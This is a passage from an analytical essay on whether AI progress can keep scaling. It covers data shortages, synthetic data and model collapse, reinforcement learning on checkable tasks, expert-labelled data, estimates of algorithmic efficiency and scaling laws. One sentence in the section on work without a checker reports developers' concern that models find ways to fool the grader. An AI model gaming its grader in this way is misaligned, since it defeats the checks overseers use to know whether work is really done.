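| 100 trillion tokens | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |

The researchers' own forecast is also 2026 to 2032. Even if the stock of text were ten times larger than estimated, that would delay the date by less than three years. Whether the web grows by 0% or 10% a year changes the date by about six months.

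The forecast depends more on which text counts as usable. In 2022 the researchers counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated text, and that training on the same text repeatedly did little harm. Each finding raised the estimate of usable text several times over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, although developers have already trained on several times that.

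Demand for training data has so far followed the trend at developers that publish their dataset sizes. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and *Slowdown After 2028* reports that a year later Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. The leading closed developers rarely disclose their datasets. By the 20-token rule, a model trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, like most of Anthropic's in 2026, would need at most 18 trillion tokens, so demand at some companies may have stopped growing for now.

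Two design choices use up text faster than the rule suggests. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they do this moderately, the stock runs out in 2027 instead of 2028. Many also build sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model could need 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly five times the effective stock.

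Running out of new text would not stop progress at once, because developers can keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is about three years of growth.

### More text from people, and other media

Developers could pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, about half as much text as the public archive Common Crawl. Their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold much more text, but using it would violate users' privacy, and the companies that own it compete with each other and may not want to share it. Even using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a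 half.

Video and images are more promising. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image and each second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, they add roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the indexed web. Under optimistic assumptions, images, video and audio could triple the available data, which would allow about ten times the compute. But tripling the data would delay the crossing by only 1.3 years.

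Any estimate of how much text video could replace is also a guess. The safety report puts video at between 1,000 trillion and 10,000 trillion tokens but warns that a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Video should certainly teach a model about objects and movement, but it is much less clear whether it makes a model better at law or programming, because researchers have done little work on how learning transfers between media.

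### Data bought from experts

Developers now spend heavily on material that the web lacks. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician, Alice Chiao, who questions models as a patient or a doctor would and corrects answers that seem misleading or alarmist. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to grade models' answers against a scoring guide (rubric) that experts in the field have agreed on. Some of them earn hundreds of dollars an hour. An analyst at the data company PitchBook values the market at $17 billion or more.

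Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About two thirds of that revenue goes to the experts who produce its data. At $100 an hour, that would buy some four million hours of work. If the experts spent all of those hours typing, they would produce about 10 billion words, less than a thousandth of the text used to train Llama 3. Expert data can therefore help only if each item is far more useful for training than a page of web text.

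Buyers in China pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150–440) for a record of how someone used an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a work task, according to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Developers could afford much more of this data, since even $17 billion is under 2% of annual AI investment, but the supply grows only as fast as companies can hire qualified people.

### Text written by models

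AI models can generate plenty of text for training. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 45 trillion tokens a year. But a model trained on such text may repeat the earlier model's mistakes and lack whatever that model left out.

If a fact appears in one sentence out of a million, and a model writes a million sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that the fact does not appear at all, even if the model has learned its frequency perfectly. The successor then cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Over many generations, rare material disappears first, and eventually the output collapses towards a few common patterns.

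Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when language models are trained on the output of earlier models. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. They then had the model continue every passage in the dataset, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. With no original text in the training data, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When 10% of the original text was kept in each round, the damage was minor.

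Real developers keep their old data, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained chains of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In some chains they replaced the text in each round, and in others they added to it. The table gives the loss for a model with 9 million parameters.

| Training text for each new model | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
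|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Only model-written text, but more of it each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | not tested |
| All text so far, including the original | 1.82 | 1.74 | not tested |

They also proved why this works in a simplified case, a chain of linear models. When each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulates, the data from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/*i*². Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the error stays below about 1.64 times that of a model trained only on the original data, however many rounds follow.

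This result suggests that adding model-written text is fairly safe, but not that it can make up for a shortage of original text. In the linear case, the added text does limited harm but never brings the error below the first model's. In the language experiments, it helped less than repeating the original text. The first model, trained on a fifth of the stories, had a loss of 2.56. Adding three rounds of model-written text lowered the loss to 2.28, but training on the original fifth three times lowered it to 1.99. These were tiny models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the original stories, so the numbers may not carry over to large models.

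Later work has not settled how much harm remains. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating real and synthetic data gives a worse final model than using real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Part of the disagreement is over terms, since the review notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without bound, while the 0.1% result concerns whether more data keeps helping. The second meaning matters more for whether synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data.

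Synthetic text works better when models rewrite real documents than when they write textbooks. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models at Meta with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text brought no advantage, and training only on model-written textbooks was clearly worse. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because the web text was unfiltered and developers normally clean theirs. The gains also looked smaller for larger models, and the study covered only one round of generation.

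*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias, went further and used no ordinary web text. Pleias expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with 600 million parameters came within 5 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests after training on far fewer tokens. It also beat models of the same size trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points, but it did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

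Both studies used stronger models to prepare the material for smaller ones. That helps small models catch up, but a developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI has suggested that such a developer could have its model reason step by step, which improves its answers, and then train the next model on those answers. It estimates that generating the text would take about as much compute as the training itself. At today's growth in compute, doubling the total would delay a developer by only about five months, but nobody has shown that the method works in pretraining at the frontier.

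### Practice on tasks with a checkable answer

The method depends on whether the answers judged better really are better. If a program can confirm that, inherited mistakes largely disappear, because only correct work enters the next round. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which synthetic data regained the usual benefits of scale once a verification signal was available.

Simulated data first succeeded in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won. For an earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, the company used roughly 100 times more compute to simulate games than to train the network. Simulators can also supply practice for robots or factories, but only if the underlying model is detailed and realistic enough, according to *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026). Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate the weather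 or a new organism precisely for long.

Mathematics and programming need no model of the physical world. For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step. For programming, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors buy companies' code along with its history of bugs and repairs. An AI developer gives a model the code from before a repair and runs tests on the model's fix. Each attempt yields a new training example with a reliable label, and a model can attempt the same task thousands of times.

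Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that one task generates 32 million tokens in a single training run if a model attempts it 64 times and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer reuses the task in five runs. Half a million such tasks would generate 16 trillion tokens in one run, slightly more than the text used to train Llama 3. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the numbers to argue that developers should pay more for good ones, but compute is the main cost of practice whoever sells the tasks.

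Developers have moved quickly toward reinforcement learning (RL). *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that RL rose from under a quarter to over half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data vendor, in six months. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion in one year on RL environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as copies of Slack or Salesforce, where a model can practise.

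Nesov doubts that reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks creates new ability. He cites an experiment that compared models before and after such training, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The models with RL training solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. On this reading, RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, and the amount of text available for training still limits its abilities.

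The worry about a ceiling on what models can learn through RL was reasonable in 2025, but it looks weaker now. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. No existing text contained the proof. The result does not show how much RL contributed, but a ceiling that allows new theorems is not much of a restriction in mathematics.

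### Work without a checker

The harder the task, the more accurate a checker must be to produce useful training data. Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the new training data is right. If the model had succeeded half the time, 95% would have been right. For 90% of the accepted answers on the hard task to be right, the checker could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers. A proof checker easily meets that standard, but an expert judging a business plan does not.

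Even programming tasks with automatic tests can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of such tasks, and a check of 138 of them found substantial faults in 59.4%, according to 虎嗅. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies. One of the interviewees' main concerns was that models find ways to fool the grader. Preventing this takes many rounds of human correction, so good tasks are hard to produce in bulk.

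The best available check on a model's slide deck or medical consultation is usually a rubric written by experts. ChinaTalk describes vendors hiring consultants and designers to write rubrics for presentations. A rubric can be used to score clear text and sensible layout, but a deck can meet every criterion and still recommend the wrong strategy, which the client may not discover for years. Each new kind of task also needs new experts, so the supply of practice tasks again depends on human labour.

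The most promising approach is to train models as graders. Epoch AI argues that judging is often easier than producing even outside mathematics, since reviewing a paper, for example, takes less skill than writing one. The safety report describes research on separate verifier models for this purpose. But a grader model learns its standards from human examples, and by the arithmetic above, a small error rate is enough to spoil the hardest tasks, which developers need most. Systems such as *Autodata*, in which AI agents build the training data, face a related problem. *Autodata* (2026) notes the concern that existing methods cannot produce tasks hard enough for the strongest models.

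Training a model on proofs and code might also make it reason better about contracts and diagnoses. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's work on RL environments, told Kantrowitz that some of this transfer happens but that it has "fundamental limitations". Scale AI profits if every field needs its own environments, so his view deserves somewhat less weight.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that the data shortage may slow AI progress without fundamentally blocking it, because compute can generate data that people no longer supply. This seems right for work that a program can check, where anyone with enough chips can generate almost unlimited data. For other work, the supply of good training signal has been growing at a rate closer to that of Mercor's revenue (70% a year) than that of compute (fivefold a year). Whether data runs short before AI can do all human work depends mainly on how far skills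 learned on checkable work carry over to other work, and much of the testimony on that comes from companies that sell training tasks.

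## Algorithms: how efficiency gains are measured and whether they can continue

Better algorithms can make up for shortages of both chips and text, since a model that reaches a given ability with less compute usually needs fewer tokens too. Researchers can't count algorithmic efficiency directly, as they can chips, so they have to infer it. Their estimates of its growth range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, which over five years compounds to a factor of 243 at the lower rate and about 780 million at the higher.

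### How to measure a better method

A method is three times as efficient as another if it reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, whether the saving comes from a new network architecture or cleaner training text.

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to repeat an old task and track how much faster it gets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But methods that reach GPT-2's level faster may not help much in training a model that writes software.

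For recent models, researchers therefore compare systems released at different times and attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability index for 179 models. It assumes that a model's score *S* depends on its training compute *F* as *S* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* sets how much the score rises with extra compute and *b* stands for everything else.

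The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute, so the slope within each family shows the effect of compute alone. The average slope was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. With *k* fixed at this value, *b* for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six times as much compute, to get the same rise from compute alone, so efficiency grows roughly sixfold a year.

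The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the gain. By the same formula, the remaining 0.25 would require compute to grow 4.5-fold a year. This is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures independently, which gives the result some support.

The weak point is *k*, because it appears in an exponent and is estimated from four models per family. The first two Llama families give efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and nobody knows why. Across all three families, plausible gains range from none to 50-fold a year.

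### Why the estimates differ

The best-known earlier figure comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of hundreds of language models, which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. The study covered only pretraining, so it missed the gains from RL, which the sixfold estimate partly includes.

The highest figures instead measure how fast others catch up with a level of ability once somebody has reached it. One such analysis is summarized in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on an index of common benchmarks, the author identified the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The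 compute needed fell about 60-fold a year by a weighted average of the lines and 16-fold by the median. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

| Estimate | Period | What it holds fixed | Gain per year | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's pretraining loss | 2.5× | 9 months |
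| Epoch AI (2024) | 2012–2023 | Performance after pretraining | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | Up to 2025 | Capability index | 6× | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Up to 2025 | Capability index | 9× | 4 months |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Index of common benchmarks | 16× | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Index of common benchmarks | 60× | 2 months |

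Critics objected that the catch-up analysis starts from wasteful models. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for weaker methods in Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, so the next model to match either one seems to show an unusually large efficiency gain. Excluding both models lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so they explain little of the result.

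A more serious problem is that the individual lines vary widely. The estimated gain was twofold a year at one level of ability and 30,000-fold at another, and some lines rest on two or three models. Developers also tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, which exaggerates the gain. I would put little weight on the figure of 60, though the evidence suggests that efficiency in catching up improves by much more than threefold a year.

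Progress should be faster for a follower than for the leader, because the follower can learn from the leader. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a 2024 report that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but did not release it, and used it to produce training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Followers can also copy techniques that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them in this way.

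The threefold and sixfold estimates are more useful than the catch-up rate for predicting the best models, because a developer at the frontier has nobody to copy. They also avoid a flaw in the catch-up rate, which counts the compute used to train a distilled model but not the compute used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason.

### What the gains consist of

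Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included new ways of encoding a word's position in a sentence and better rules for adjusting the network's values. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, since the separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the standard network of the early 2010s, but the improvements together delivered 7.9-fold.

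Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: about twofold for sparse models, 1.7-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to threefold for better data. Even with these, the total is only about 76-fold.

Data probably matters more when progress is measured by what a model can do instead of by its loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay attributes this 600-fold drop to roughly 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from carefully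 selected educational text. The split is a guess by an author who admits to no experience training language models, but a large share for data seems right. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

These tallies do not include the largest recent change, the introduction of reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The switch also made each answer more expensive, so part of the gain comes from extra inference compute.

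Engineering gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips, then buys more of them, and the added traffic between chips cuts this to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, they may report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the company is only using its chips as well as it did before the purchase. Multiplying the reported gain by the growth in chips counts it twice. The essay suggests that this may explain part of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years.

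### Gains that appear only at scale

Small improvements don't explain most of the 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs get larger.

The bigger change was the switch around 2017 from LSTM networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary, to the Transformer, which compares each token directly with the earlier ones. In small experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the fitted lines gives a gap of about 77 times at the size of 2017 training runs and about 350 times at the size of 2023 runs.

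The second change corrected a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues derived the original rule in 2020. It favoured larger models over more text, partly because their test runs were too small to reveal the error. In 2022, researchers replaced it with what became the 20-token rule. The correction makes little difference to small training runs but gave a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at the scale of 2023 training runs.

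Multiplying the gains from the two changes by a 2.6-fold gain from everything else gives a total gain of roughly 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress.

The measured growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on which model is used for comparison. A present-day sparse Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the advantage increases with compute and the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows exponential progress even though nobody has invented anything new.

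If compute stops growing quickly, some measured algorithmic progress should stop too. The two growth rates imply that the advantage over an LSTM is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.35. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects once budgets level off, that advantage would grow by about 12% a year instead of 63%.

The calculation of effective compute in the first section needs a similar correction. If we set aside the two scale-dependent changes and credit everything else to small, steady improvements, including the 6.5-fold gap between the reconstruction and the 2024 estimate, those improvements total about 17-fold in a decade, or 1.3-fold a year. The essay gives the same rate for learning algorithms since 2018. Using a yearly gain of 1.3-fold instead of 3-fold in the DeepMind multiplication cuts five-year growth from 180,000-fold to about 2,800-fold.

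I think algorithmic gains could continue even if computing power stopped growing. Another switch like the one to Transformers would add a large one-off gain, even with a fixed amount of compute. The value of a scale-dependent method depends on how much compute a developer has, and a developer with a hundred thousand chips keeps them when growth stops. The greater worry is that researchers without spare compute may never discover ideas that help only in huge runs, because those ideas look unimpressive in small tests.

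The experiments also leave considerable doubt. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures come from extending the fitted lines to training runs of about 10²² FLOP. Earlier studies mostly found that changing the architecture did not affect how performance scales. The work stops in 2023, before RL became a large part of training.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has since given some evidence on whether progress continues when training runs stay small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable available, and outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used.

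Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOPs for training most of this year's Claude models includes RL, co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov replied there that, because the figure covers only "most" models, the company's largest, Fable and Mythos, could have used more. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

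Comparing these models with Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and took at least five times as much compute, gives a rough rate of efficiency growth. Even if the first smaller Claude model to surpass Grok 4 came out as late as November 2026, efficiency would have risen at least fivefold in 16 months, or more than threefold a year. The comparison has the same flaw as the catch-up estimates, since xAI may have used its compute less carefully than others.

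This is evidence against the view that algorithmic gains require ever-larger training runs, but much weaker evidence that they can continue without more compute. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and AI companies use much of their compute for experiments and for generating training data. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. No leading company's total compute has stopped growing, so there is no direct test of whether gains would continue if it did.

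Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the gains to speed up. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Pachocki argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. The 2022 correction is an example of such an idea, since anyone with enough compute could have found it in 2020.

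The same history supports a more cautious view. In the decade Gundlach and colleagues studied, two changes produced most of the efficiency gains, and two changes are a poor basis for estimating a yearly growth rate. New ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, unless AI systems do enough of the searching.

### Whether there is a best possible algorithm

In some other areas of computing, mathematicians have proved limits on how much algorithms can improve. One example is sorting a list by comparing items two at a time. A list of *n* items can start in *n*! different orders, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of those that remain. Any method therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, needs at most 19 million, so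 no later method could reduce the worst-case number by more than 2.5%.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) and found that nearly half had hardly improved since the first algorithm in the family, while about one in seven had improved far more than computer hardware. Other fields therefore provide no typical rate of improvement to apply to AI. Even a long run of improvement can end suddenly when a method reaches its optimum.

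Nobody has proved such a limit for training AI. A proof requires an exact definition of the task, and "write good software" has none. Even a proven limit applies only to the kind of method the proof covers. For example, a computer can sort whole numbers faster than the bound above by grouping them by their digits instead of comparing them. The sorting result shows that an optimum can exist and that engineers can stay close to it for decades, but it doesn't show how close today's training methods are to one.

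Some gains have obvious ceilings, though. Engineers cannot use more than 100% of a chip's speed or store a number in less than one bit. The essay concludes that such optimisations may give a 20-fold gain over a careless first version but cannot sustain exponential improvement for many years.

Efficiency at any fixed level of ability must also stop improving at some point. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell threefold a year for 20 years, training such a model would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single modern chip can do in a few seconds. At 60-fold a year, compute would fall that far in just over five years. That seems implausibly little for a model that has to learn the contents of a large library, so the catch-up rates cannot last long for any one level. They could still last for the field as a whole if developers keep reaching new levels, each with its own inefficiencies to remove.

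### What the brain shows

People who think large gains are still possible often point to the human brain. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about half a billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 30,000 times as many. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over those 20 years. The 72-day training run of Llama 3.1 405B used about 47,000 megawatt-hours, or 13,000 times as much.

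Most of the energy gap, however, comes from hardware rather than algorithms. By Sharma's rough estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 20 years. Training Llama took only about six times as many. The remaining factor of about 2,000 is the difference in energy per operation, and silicon can probably close only part of it.

The brain's efficiency is evidence for only a few more years of algorithmic gains at the historical rate, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for decades of them. Grok 4's training used about 80 times as much compute as a brain uses in its first 20 years, and Sharma's uncertainty range runs from 8 to 800 times. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would close an 80-fold gap in four years and an 800-fold gap in six. Gains could continue after that, since nobody has shown that evolution found the best possible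 method.

The data gap is much larger, though comparing word counts overstates it. Children also learn from what they see and touch, which the word count leaves out. Part of a language model's extra reading also goes toward breadth, since it covers more languages and professions than any one person masters.

Evolution may also have given the brain a head start. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold less than 800 megabytes, while the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is too small to pass on much knowledge, but it could easily describe a very good method of learning. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop that method, and the 20-year count does not include that process.

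Even after generous deductions, the brain is good evidence that a learner can reach human ability without reading most of the web. If so, running out of text would limit current methods but not AI in general. It is much less clear that developers can build such a learner by improving Transformers step by step. The essay predicts that a later kind of AI will need little training data or compute, but that building it will take a change of approach.

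## How more input turns into ability, and where the returns shrink

Even if developers keep finding more chips, more text and better methods, how much the next model improves depends on how training inputs turn into ability. Researchers have measured how prediction error changes with compute across a huge range of model sizes. The relationship between prediction error and useful work is much less regular.

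### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute, the usual form is

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

Here *L* is the pretraining loss and *C* is the compute used in training. *L*₀ is the loss floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. The floor exists because some text, such as a randomly generated password, can't be predicted however much a model trains. Better methods and data make the constant *a* smaller. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the loss falls toward the floor as compute increases. More compute can reduce only the second term, which is the excess loss above the floor.

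If *b* = 0.05, multiplying compute by *k* multiplies the excess by *k* to the power −0.05. Halving the excess therefore requires *k* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times as much compute.

| Compute multiplied by | Excess loss that remains | Time needed if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 5 months |
| 10 | 89% | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 79% | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | 71% | 4.3 years |
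| 1,000,000 | 50% | 8.6 years |

People who expect steady progress look at the last column. As long as compute grows fivefold a year, the excess shrinks by 7.7% a year, and a developer can forecast the loss of a large run from a series of small ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has summed this up by writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes the passage in order to criticise it.

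People who expect a stall look at the first column. The first tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the excess, and the next removes 11% of what is left but takes ten times as much additional compute. An extra FLOP at the end of a run ten times larger reduces the excess by only about an eleventh as much. Both groups are right about the curve, but they disagree about whether compute will keep multiplying. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects once budgets level off, the excess would shrink by 1.7% a year instead of 7.7%.

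The figure of a million depends heavily on *b*. The 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent near 0.05 using a formula with no floor. The 2022 study behind the 20-token rule included a floor. In its fit, the loss above that floor falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about 100 times as much compute.

Part of this difference comes from the floor. The current rate at which loss is falling equals *b* times the excess over the floor, so a fit with a high floor and a large *b* can match today's progress as well as a fit with no floor and a small *b*. For a model with a loss of 2, a floor of 0 with *b* = 0.05 gives the same current rate as a floor of 1.5 with *b* = 0.2. After a millionfold increase in compute, the first formula gives a loss of 1.0, still far above its floor, while the second gives 1.53, which is almost at its floor.

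### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Developers had long kept their loss figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured as log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that the models had not seen. Log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the model is given "I really like" and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

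The table converts OpenAI's figures back into probabilities, using a geometric average.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
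| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Differences in per-token probability multiply over a long text, so a rise from 40% to 47% may be enough to separate a chatbot from a research mathematician. Over 100 tokens, a gap of 0.15 per token in log-probability means that the newer model gives the real text *e*¹⁵, or about three million, times the probability that GPT-4 does.

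Long tasks magnify small improvements in the same way. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. If only finished jobs are counted, a steady decline in the error rate would look like a sudden new ability. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent jumps in ability may come from this kind of measurement choice. This effect would also explain why returns that shrink steeply when measured by loss do not have to shrink as steeply when measured by usefulness.

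### The floor is unknown

OpenAI's post acknowledges that nobody knows how inherently unpredictable its test data is, and so nobody knows how far the loss can fall. Any model's loss is an upper bound on the lowest possible loss, but there is no comparable lower bound. Finding one would require knowing how much of a programmer's next line can be predicted from the code before it.

OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but it also expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger gains in ability. The table uses the scaling law, with *b* fixed at 0.05, to estimate how much effective compute each drop in loss would take under different guesses about the floor.

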